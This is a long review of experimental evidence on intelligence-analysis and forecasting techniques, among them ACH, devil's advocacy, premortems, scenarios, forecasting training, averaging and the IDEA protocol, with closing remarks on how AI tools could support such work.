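Later studies found less support for ACH. Martha Whitesmith tested it on an intelligence scenario and, as Karvetski and Mandel report, found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In 2020, Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case in which a suspect seemed guilty and let them choose what further evidence to collect. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports that students in both the ACH group and the comparison group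 asked more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might confirm guilt. ACH made no difference to how guilty they thought the suspect was. The comparison group had received some information about cognitive bias, which may have made them more wary of it. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

ACH can correct bias only if analysts are biased to begin with, so Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested for the bias in 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. They gave participants completed matrices with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence. In one matrix, with strong evidence counted double, hypothesis A had 9 points in favour and 10 against, and hypothesis B had 6 in favour and 4 against. People who look only at supporting evidence choose A, while people who subtract the points against from the points in favour choose B (which scores 2, compared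 with −1 for A). A second matrix identified those who looked only at the evidence against. Two-thirds of the group weighed both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on evidence against.

The researchers conclude that most analysts do not have the fault that ACH was designed to correct. This slightly overstates their findings, because the analysts were given matrices with the ratings already filled in and so could not rate evidence too generously when it supported a hypothesis they favoured, the bias that appeared in the Iowa experiment. Another result is more worrying for ACH. When people learned that much of the evidence for their preferred hypothesis came from poor sources, 98% of those who weighed the evidence on both sides changed their minds, compared with three of the nine who counted only the evidence against, as ACH tells analysts to do.

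In a companion experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, the same researchers varied only the layout of the evidence. When the hypotheses were in columns, as in ACH, 62% of people chose the hypothesis with more support and ignored the larger amount of evidence against it. When the evidence was written out as text, 67% did so, and when each hypothesis had its own row, 39% did. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read about one hypothesis at a time. The experiment used a single problem, so the finding needs repeating, but it raises doubt about Heuer's view that working through one item of evidence at a time was perhaps the most valuable part of the method.

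### Uncertain evidence, and a Bayesian alternative

Real intelligence usually comes in phrases such as "likely" rather than exact percentages, and from sources who may be wrong or lying. Karvetski and Mandel used evidence of this kind in an experiment that asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. In one case, a background check indicated that the suspect was "likely" a street artist. One informant, whose reliability nobody could judge, agreed. A second informant, rated completely reliable, called the suspect a gang member.

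Before seeing any cases, the participants said what probabilities they attached to these descriptions. The researchers could then use Bayes' theorem to calculate what each person ought to conclude, given that person's own assumptions. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, and thinks that the first informant is right 55% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The odds that the suspect is a street artist are then:

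After the background check: 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

After the first informant: 3 × (0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 3.67

After the second informant: 3.67 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 0.19

Odds of 0.19 to 1 mean a 16% chance of a street artist and an 84% chance of a gang member.

The researchers randomly assigned some participants to work through an online imitation of the ACH software, and the rest used no set method. The ACH users' probabilities were no closer than the other group's to the ones that each person's own assumptions implied. Both groups gave answers that were far too close to 50/50. Their assumptions implied answers that were on average 33 percentage points away from 50/50, but their actual answers were only 13 points away after the researchers rescaled each pair to sum to 100%.

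ACH also did not make people more consistent. Each case had a second version with the words "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities. ACH users' answers differed by 22 points between versions and the others' answers by 18 points, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

The matrices suggest one way the method goes wrong. If a participant thinks an informant is right only half the time, the informant's claim should count equally for both hypotheses. But such claims moved the ACH scores about a third as much as evidence the participant considered certain. Participants seem to have marked a claim that the suspect was a street artist as "consistent" with that hypothesis just because the words matched.

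These participants were not analysts, and they learned ACH from one introductory slide and the instructions built into the task. The cases also had no correct answers, so the experiment tested only whether people's judgements agreed with one another and with their own assumptions. Better-trained users might do better, but the confusion over what "consistent" means comes from the method itself.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a mathematically sounder procedure based on Bayes' theorem. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with related items of evidence. A sound formula is evidently not enough when people still have to supply and interpret its inputs.

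In the same experiment, people acting as analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that their probabilities became less coherent, and that they were not significantly more or less accurate than people who had not used the method. The average of the participants' answers was more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew as more people's answers were averaged. This is consistent with ACH pushing many people's errors in the same direction.

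### Two reviews, and what remains untested

Reviewers disagree about this research. In a 2017 review of twelve structured techniques, Coulthart wrote that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this verdict unwarranted. The tests available by then were weak. Besides the Iowa experiment, they included one by Convertino and colleagues in which all nine three-person student teams used ACH, so there was no comparison group without it. Kretz and colleagues had studied 27 junior engineers, but compared ACH with two techniques whose main purpose is not to test hypotheses.

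Wilcox and Mandel (2024) had more evidence to review in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*. They found seven articles describing six experiments, and concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. They advise agencies not to make ACH or training in it compulsory. Mandel helped run the tribe, graffiti and Bayesian experiments, so he is hardly neutral. But Whitesmith and the teams behind the Iowa and law-student experiments, who worked separately from him, did not find a reliable benefit either.

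Wilcox and Mandel's case that ACH brings no benefit is stronger than the opposing case. The evidence that ACH does harm is weaker. The difference in accuracy among the British analysts may be due to chance. ACH made people's probabilities less coherent in the Bayesian comparison, but it made no clear difference to their totals in the graffiti cases. The drop in attention to base rates is the best-supported harm, and even that finding comes from one trial of 50 people.

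Small samples can hide modest effects. With 25 people in each group, a real difference as large as the one between the British analysts would reach statistical significance only about one time in three. Whitesmith points out that many published experiments on bias had fewer than 50 participants and did not necessarily lack statistical power. This is fair if the effect is large. But Gustafson argues only that structured techniques are worth using for a modest gain in accuracy, which these experiments could easily have missed.

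The artificial tasks are a more serious limitation. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method which fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on an untidy one. This is reasonable for combining evidence, but ACH is also supposed to help analysts think of hypotheses and detect deception. Heuer argued that, in the case of India's nuclear test, ACH would have led analysts to list a possibility they had overlooked. The researchers in the tribe, Iowa and graffiti experiments supplied the hypotheses themselves, so they barely tested ACH's first step, which is to list them. They also told the British analysts that the detainee had taken a truth serum, which ruled out the deception that ACH was first meant to detect. Kretz and colleagues counted the hypotheses their engineers produced and found that ACH users did not consistently produce more, but a study of 27 engineers is weak evidence.

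The effect of ACH may also depend on an analyst's experience. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that it may harm the best analysts' judgement most, by drawing their attention from the subject to the procedure, while helping the weakest somewhat. The Iowa results give this some support. We can't tell from the British trial, because most of its analysts were early in their careers.

The experiments also provide little evidence about teams. Most participants worked alone, although Heuer valued the matrix partly because it lets colleagues find the exact point on which they disagree. The student teams studied by Convertino and colleagues still showed confirmation bias when they used ACH together, and the bias was stronger in teams whose members started with similar beliefs. Because the study had no comparison group, we can't tell whether the teams would have been more biased without ACH.

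## Do other structured techniques have better evidence behind them?

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of many structured techniques. According to Artner and colleagues, the US Marine Corps and RAND compiled 28 for battlefield intelligence alone. An AI assistant can most easily imitate those that mainly produce text, such as arguing against a conclusion, writing scenarios, imagining how a plan failed or setting out an argument claim by claim. A language model can do any of these in seconds, so it matters whether they helped when people did them by hand.

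### Devil's advocacy

In devil's advocacy, a group appoints one member to argue against the majority view, whatever that member really thinks. This is supposed to stop the group from agreeing too early.

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, doubted that someone playing a part could have the same effect as someone who really disagrees. Nemeth describes two experiments that tested this in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article in the magazine Spirituality & Health. In the first, groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case, but the researchers had written all the messages in advance. Each participant saw two others agree that the award should be low. In some groups the remaining member argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The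 arguments were identical either way.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position. This was perhaps because the exercise had mainly given them practice in defending it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers published the second experiment in 2001. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant suggested as many solutions as possible. The researchers tried three versions of the devil's advocate. None of them led people to suggest more solutions, even the one in which everybody knew that the advocate believed the assigned argument. Sincere dissent did, although the script was the same. Nemeth thinks that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role, partly because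 they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

Neither experiment measured accuracy, since there is no correct award for pain and suffering, and a long list of solutions may not lead to a good decision. Devil's advocacy looks better in studies of decision quality. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, each team member knew things the others did not, so the team could find the best option only by pooling its knowledge. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, though they also had more personal conflict. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary by Charles Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also report that past research favoured the technique over unchallenged expert advice.

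These findings are compatible, because the researchers compared devil's advocacy with different things. An appointed critic may be better than no critic but still a poor replacement for a colleague who sincerely disagrees. This could limit an AI assistant's usefulness in this role, because a user who asks for a counterargument knows that the assistant produced it on request. Nemeth's participants believed they were dealing with other people, so the result may not carry over to AI assistants. But sincere dissenters are easy to find when a risk is contested, and an assistant might help more by finding the best argument that one of them has actually made.

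### Scenarios

In a scenario exercise, analysts choose a few forces likely to shape a situation and combine them into several stories about how it could develop. They may also list signs that would show which story is coming true. The exercise is meant to counter the habit of assuming that present trends will continue.

Artner and colleagues report that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran two experiments, described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Unlike most research on structured techniques, these experiments measured accuracy directly.

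This could happen through the inflation seen in the tribe puzzle, since scenarios split up the future much as the four tribes split up "friendly" and "hostile". Suppose a government has a 10% chance of falling this year. An analyst writes one story in which the army mutinies, another in which the currency collapses and a third in which the president dies without an agreed successor. If each story feels about 10% likely, the total comes to 30%. Over many such questions, a forecaster who said 10% would average a Brier score of 0.09, and one who said 30% would average a worse score of 0.13.

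Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a handbook of structured techniques together, replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they may face, not to predict. That is a fair description of the purpose, and a government that has thought about a coup in advance may respond to one better even if it overestimated the probability. But the two uses are hard to separate. One of the CIA papers that Artner and colleagues read presented a most likely future and two alternatives. Many scenario specialists outside government would leave out such labels because they draw attention away from the alternatives, and analysts within the agencies disagree about whether to use them. Leaving them out may not solve the problem, because a minister who reads three vivid stories about a government falling will still form some impression of how likely it is to fall.

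### The premortem

In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has failed badly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, they take turns reading the reasons out, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. Gary Klein, who popularised the method in a 2007 article, intended it to reduce overconfidence and to let people raise doubts they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness.

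The premortem's best-known statistic is wrong. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". In *The premortem*, Collins checked the 1989 experiment behind this claim and found that people had produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers had not assessed whether the reasons were any good.

Later experiments show fairly consistently that a premortem lowers confidence. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Collins reports that the premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students about a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Those who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it succeeding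 or did an unrelated task, a large effect (d = 0.81, where d measures a difference in units of the typical spread between people). In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no clear difference.

Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were too confident to begin with. Take two forecasters who are right 70% of the time. One says 90% and the other says 60%, and a premortem lowers both figures by 20 points. Their average Brier scores change like this:

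Overconfident forecaster, 90% to 70%: 0.25 to 0.21 (better)

Underconfident forecaster, 60% to 40%: 0.22 to 0.30 (worse)

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports another drawback. Its three preregistered experiments and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all, covered predictions about basketball and fantasy football, personal health goals and anagram puzzles. The premortem made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but it also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to take action, such as looking for more information or changing their prediction.

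The evidence is better for premortems used as Klein intended, to find weaknesses in a plan. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics then scored their work without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether the teams had foreseen the unexpected problems that later occurred, and the premortem teams did better at this too.

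This comes close to a test of accuracy, although teams got credit for naming the right danger and not for judging its probability, and only about 20 teams took part. Peabody's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017) found that premortems had smaller advantages over another method in which people also think about failure. A premortem produced more reasons than imagining the worst case in one experiment with 82 people, but not in another with 72. In a third experiment, with 52 army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they planned with a premortem than when they used the standard military procedure.

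### Argument mapping

An argument map is a diagram with a conclusion at the top, the reasons for it underneath, and objections attached to the claims they dispute. A popular version follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated the evidence for a claim from the "warrant", the assumption that allows someone to infer the claim from the evidence. In a map about India's 1998 nuclear test, the claim would be that no test was near. The evidence would be that satellites had seen no preparations, and the warrant would be that satellites would have seen any preparations. The map puts this assumption in its own box, where a colleague might question it.

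In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues noted that some intelligence software already used the format, although no controlled research had shown that it helps people evaluate or communicate arguments. *Template-Based Structured Argumentation*, from the research institute SRI, describes a tool that breaks an intelligence problem into a hierarchy of standard questions. It reports that experiments showed faster and better assessments, but "better" refers to the quality of the assessment, and the evidence comes from the tool's developers. A map also has no built-in way to turn its boxes into a probability, and two experts could agree on every box but disagree about how much each one matters.

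### TRACE and SWARM

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for two projects that tried to improve on the older techniques by putting them into software and involving more people.

The TRACE project began by interviewing nine current and former analysts about how they work. Its developers came to doubt that analysts should have to follow fixed steps, and Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) summarised their early results as favouring a light structure over a rigid one. The team then ran a preregistered experiment with online US volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. Some reasoned without help, some used a typical technique with steps in a set order, and some used TRACE, which supports the same kind of work but lets people move through it more freely. The researchers scored the written answers with a codebook and a key for each case, and the TRACE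 users' reasoning scored highest.

This trial is more informative than most of its kind because it compared TRACE with an ordered technique, and the result suggests that the form of the help matters, not just the presence of structure. But the trial measured the quality of people's reasoning, not the accuracy of their conclusions. TRACE may also have differed from the other technique in more than its flexibility. A technical fault let some people in a control group comment on the source documents, which affected 40 responses.

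The other project, SWARM (Smartly-assembled Wiki-style Argument Marshalling), is based at the University of Melbourne. Its platform lets groups draft and improve a report together. The researchers based their method on the Delphi technique, in which people answer separately, see what the others wrote, and then revise. In one study, *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2022) gave teams of 5 to 21 volunteers 48 hours to work on problems that had correct answers, including logic questions, probability puzzles and photographs whose location the teams had to find. The teams produced 279 written explanations for 17 problems, and raters compared pairs of explanations and picked the better justified one.

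Larger teams wrote better explanations. When comparing a team of 21 with a team of 5, six experts in reasoning preferred the larger team's work 85% of the time, and 218 untrained raters did so 82% of the time. However, the experts saw almost no difference between teams of 10 and teams of 15. Marcoci and colleagues had expected larger teams to do better because they are more likely to include someone who knows the answer. For example, someone who recognises the phone booths of São Paulo in a photograph can settle the question by sending the others a link to a street view. Contested risks can't be settled this way, so larger teams may have less of an advantage there.

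The study does not show whether the SWARM method itself helped. The teams used two ways of working together, and the researchers had planned to test which led to more accurate answers. They left that comparison out because this paper is about how to rate reasoning.

### What 63 intelligence products can show

Nearly all of these experiments used students, volunteers or planning exercises. Artner and colleagues instead reviewed 63 intelligence products written by working analysts at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies.

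| | Products | Used a structured technique | Used scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| National Intelligence Council, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| CIA and DIA papers on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 18 | 10 |

The 18 products that used a technique generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes. Most of the others predicted that the current situation or trend would continue. The reviewers thought many of these were still excellent, but some would have been more useful with an alternative outcome included.

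The techniques may not have caused this difference. Part of it is true by definition, because ten of the 18 products used scenarios, and a paper that sets out several futures will always cover more outcomes than a paper that sets out one.

Analysts also chose when to use a technique. Many told the reviewers that structured techniques take too long when a deadline is short, so those who used one may have had more time, which could have broadened their papers anyway. The subjects differed too. All of the products that used a technique were mainly about how a situation might develop, while some of the others dealt with factual questions, for which a range of futures would make little sense. Some analysts may also have used a technique without mentioning it, although the reviewers thought this unlikely in most of the CIA papers.

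Finding out what a technique does would take an experiment, because reading more papers would not remove these problems. The experiment would randomly assign analysts to use the technique or not, and give everyone the same questions and deadline. Artner and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the 63 products, and they recommend controlled experiments of this general kind.

### Why the evidence is so mixed

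The research suggests that structured techniques reliably change what people write down and how confident they feel, but there is much less evidence that they make judgements more accurate. The clearest gains come from devil's advocacy when a team has to pool scattered facts, and from the premortem when it has to find flaws in a plan. In both tasks, a team can fail because nobody mentions something important. Estimating the probability of a contested risk is closer to forecasting than to either of these tasks, and scenario exercises made forecasts less accurate when Tetlock tested them.

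One explanation is that the methods help people produce objections, stories or reasons but include no way to decide how much weight to give them. ACH has the same gap between spotting useful evidence and combining it.

Another is that people do not follow the methods properly. Most of the British analysts trained in ACH did not, and the TRACE result is consistent with people resisting rigid steps. An AI assistant could carry out every step itself, but two results suggest that better compliance would not be enough. In the graffiti experiment, software took people through ACH and their probabilities were still no better. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested something similar on language models, which do not get bored or run short of time. Telling the models to analyse scenarios and then do a premortem improved their average score by just 0.004,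 which could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Models have become much more capable since then, though, and they may not use a technique the way a person would.

Defenders of structured techniques prefer a third explanation, that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. Heuer thought it more sensible to assess the quality of analysis than its accuracy, and the TRACE experiment did this. The SWARM study gives the idea some support, because untrained raters preferred the explanation attached to the more accurate answer 68% of the time, and experts did so 78% of the time. So good reasoning and correct answers tend to go together, but this may be largely because people who know the answer find it easier to explain. A technique that improves the explanation without adding knowledge could raise the quality rating but not the accuracy of the answer. Language models could have this effect, because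 they can improve the wording of almost any argument.

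## What have averaging, recalibration and forecasting training achieved?

Structured techniques give analysts little help with estimating probabilities. Some researchers have worked on this directly, either by correcting people's estimates afterwards or by training people to forecast and scoring their forecasts against what happens. Both approaches have a better record than Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH).

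### Making the numbers add up

Coherentization replaces a person's incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set. Mandel and colleagues give the example of an analyst who assigns the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, which sum to 1.

"Nearest" refers to the straight-line distance between the old and new sets, found by squaring each change, adding the squares and taking the square root:

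Take 0.05 from each tribe: √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.100

Divide each number by 1.2: √(0.033² + 0.05² + 0.067² + 0.05²) = 0.103

Take all 0.2 from the largest: √(0.2²) = 0.200

No other set can beat the equal cut. Suppose one tribe loses 0.05 + x and another loses 0.05 − x. Their squared changes add up to 2 × 0.05² + 2x², which is smallest when x is zero. Evening out any two unequal cuts therefore always shortens the distance. (If an equal cut would push a probability below zero, the method stops at zero and takes the rest from the other hypotheses.)

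For the 50 British analysts, this correction reduced the mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers reduced it further to 0.09, 61% below the original error. Dividing each analyst's numbers by their total would have reduced the error slightly more than coherentization did, to 0.13, but one puzzle isn't enough to determine which method is better in general.

These improvements are large, but the analysts' original estimates were poor. Even after coherentization, the typical analyst did no better than someone who gave every tribe 25%, and the average of all 50 analysts did only about as well as using each tribe's share of the population as the estimate.

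Mandel and colleagues qualify this result by putting random numbers through the same procedure. Coherentization reduced the error from 0.33 to 0.21, and averaging then reduced it further, by about as much as it had for the analysts. Random numbers contain no knowledge, so this part of the gain came only from pulling scattered answers towards the middle, which is a fairly good answer in this puzzle. If the correct probabilities had been 97% for one tribe and 1% for each of the others, averaging random answers would hardly have helped.

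Averaging improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes but did not improve the ranking produced by random answers, so the analysts evidently had some real knowledge that individual errors had hidden. Most of the reduction in error came from averaging just three people, although the ranking kept improving in larger groups.

The researchers also gave more weight to analysts whose original numbers were more coherent, but this did slightly worse than a plain average. The same weighting had helped in an earlier study of general knowledge questions, perhaps because incoherent answers there came from people who did not know the facts. In the tribe puzzle, everyone had the same information.

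The main result, that coherentization and averaging produce large gains, held up in a second experiment, in which Karvetski and colleagues compared ACH with a Bayesian procedure.

Coherentization can only help when someone has answered several related questions. If an expert gives only a single probability of catastrophe, it has no other answer to be inconsistent with. Also asking for the probability of no catastrophe may not reveal much inconsistency, since the analysts were already coherent when they had only "friendly" and "hostile" to judge. The expert would have to split the question further, for instance by cause or by decade.

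### Correcting excessive caution

Recalibration adjusts probabilities to match a forecaster's record. If the events that an agency calls 70% likely happen 85% of the time, a reader can treat its next 70% as 85%. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research that found intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious in this way, and that moving them closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error.

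Averages are often too cautious even when the individual forecasts are sound. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of independent evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds:

(7 ÷ 3) × (7 ÷ 3) = 49 ÷ 9, or 84%

Suppose two people start at 50% and each arrive at a forecast of 70% from independent evidence. The average is still 70%, although their combined evidence supports a higher figure. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. Here, squaring the odds gives 84%. But if both people had read the same report, 70% would have been right and 84% would be overconfident. People who combine forecasts therefore need past results to judge how far to move the average, and whether to move it away from 50% or towards it.

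### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency that funded TRACE and SWARM, held a forecasting tournament on world events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Five university-based groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) describes more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events in the tournament's first two years.

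In the tournament, the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or in online teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). After the first year, it put the 60 best performers into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The researchers added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so answering 50% to every yes/no question would score 0.50 instead of 0.25, as on the simpler scale.

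| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training reduced the score of people working alone by 8%. Working in a team reduced it by 18%, and combining the two reduced it by 28%. Teams did better for more than one reason. In the first year, some people worked alone but could see others' forecasts. They were more accurate than people who worked alone without seeing them, but less accurate than people in teams, who could also share news and criticise one another's reasons.

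Superforecasters had about half the error of untrained people working alone. The researchers had chosen them for their results, so this comparison does not show how much a method would help an ordinary expert. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in regular teams. But their advantage did not shrink in the second year, which suggests that their first-year results were not merely luck.

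### What the training taught

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training for all four years. It never took more than an hour, and it improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%. The first version had five parts:

- Find a comparison class, meaning a set of similar cases, and see how often the event happened in them.
- Look at historical trends.
- Average several estimates, such as polls, models and expert opinions.
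- Use mathematical models where they exist.
- Watch for predictable biases such as overconfidence.

Chang and colleagues apply base rates to Iraq. Around the time of the 2003 invasion, about 13% of the world's countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These figures could not show whether Iraq had them, and a narrower class, such as countries that had used chemical weapons before, would give a higher figure. Even so, the low overall rates should have made analysts hesitate before expressing near certainty that Iraq had such weapons, and Chang and colleagues found no record that anyone had considered them.

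Comparison classes may also have been the most useful part of the training. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than the others. The political principles the project had added by then, such as considering who holds power and what they want, had no such link with accuracy. This is only a correlation, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier to forecast.

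The first year also included a separate course on scenarios, which resembled the training that intelligence agencies already gave. It improved scores by 11%, which seems to conflict with Tetlock's earlier finding that scenario exercises made predictions worse. But this course also taught people to avoid overpredicting change and to make their probabilities sum to 100%. Scenarios may do less harm when people learn to control the inflated probabilities they cause.

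The training warned people about biases, yet it seems to have worked mainly by reducing random scatter. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model to divide forecasting error into bias, missing information and noise (random scatter). Among people working alone, training lowered the Brier score by 6.2% through less noise and by only 0.8% through less bias, relative to the untrained group, with no gain in information. Teamwork clearly reduced both bias and noise. The division depends on the model's assumptions, and any systematic error that the model misses could show up as noise.

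Averaging removes much the same kind of error as training. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a simple average works almost entirely by reducing noise. Training people and then averaging their answers may therefore improve accuracy less than the two separate results suggest, and neither does much to correct a bias that everyone shares.

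*Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd by using training, motivated teams and markets, elite teams, and better formulas for combining forecasts. The best formula gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1.

Some evidence also comes from working analysts. Mandel and colleagues describe a classified prediction market where US analysts forecast events and could see the group's combined estimate. Their forecasts in the market were substantially more accurate than forecasts analysts had made on the same questions in the usual way.

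### Delphi and IDEA

Expert groups often have to estimate quantities that nobody has measured. The Delphi method, on which SWARM is based, keeps their answers anonymous, which makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to dominate. The experts usually revise their answers over several rounds until they largely agree.

In a variation called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), each expert first researches the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons and make a second private estimate. A coordinator averages the final answers, so the group doesn't have to agree.

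In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with 76 people and questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish the next survey would find. They split the participants randomly into eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds of estimates. Of the 44 who changed any of their best estimates, 36 became more accurate overall. One participant withdrew an estimate of 60 starfish per survey run and suggested 0.6, which was much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

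The groups' average estimates improved much less than their members' individual estimates. When a group's average changed between rounds, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. Presumably, much of the error that individuals corrected had already cancelled out in the first average. The group ranges did become more reliable. They were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, and the actual rate rose from 69% to 77%.

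The experiment had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the answers. The case for using a group is stronger. In the second round, six of the eight averages were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals, and groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people together. Choosing one outstanding expert in advance would have been difficult, because neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy.

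### The conditions these successes needed

These researchers could learn what worked because they had many questions, whereas one result can easily mislead. For example, in 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

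The questions also had clear answers that arrived soon. The project's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organisers chose questions for which a sensible forecast would fall between 10% and 90%. The results therefore offer little evidence on whether training helps people distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, or judge events decades away. Even simple questions can end up without a clear answer. Hemming and colleagues had to drop one about stranded turtles because the responsible agency changed how it collected the data.

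Feedback mattered too, but it is unclear how much people learned from it, because everyone in the tournament could see their own scores and there was no group without feedback for comparison. Chang and colleagues found that returning forecasters were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, though people who updated their forecasts more often did better. Recalibration needs feedback in any case, because it uses a forecaster's past results to correct new forecasts.

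Averaging helps only when the judges' errors are at least partly independent. The success of teams is consistent with this, because the scores in the table are for individual members. Discussion can make each member more accurate while making their errors more alike.

Contested risks meet few of these conditions, and even choosing an average is difficult. Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The ordinary average is 10.4%, almost all of it due to the third expert. The median is 1%. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives a probability of 1.6%. Researchers can compare the methods' track records on short-term questions, but no such record exists for rare catastrophes.

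### What an AI tool could do cheaply

Much of this work is clerical. Software can already check whether probabilities sum to 100%, correct them and average them. A language model could also detect that two questions in different reports are logically linked and, if an expert's answers to them conflict, ask the expert about it before correcting them. The expert may have made a mistake or interpreted a question differently.

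An assistant could also coordinate an IDEA group. In the reef study, a researcher collected comments by email and sent each group a compilation every day for ten days of discussion. The whole exercise took five weeks. An assistant could compile the comments in minutes and point out when two experts have read a question differently. It could suggest comparison classes, although someone would still have to judge which one fits. It could also remind people to update their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% made soon after a question opened were right only about 70% of the time, mostly because people did not return to them.

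AI forecasting systems already average and recalibrate their own answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents research the same question separately. A plain average of their forecasts was hard to beat. The system adds a supervising model that identifies disagreements and searches for evidence to settle them. It then extremizes the result, moving it further from 50%, because the models' forecasts were often about 60% when 85% would have been right. Repeated runs are easy to produce, but they are not equivalent to consulting independent experts, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites evidence that even different leading models can make highly correlated forecasts.

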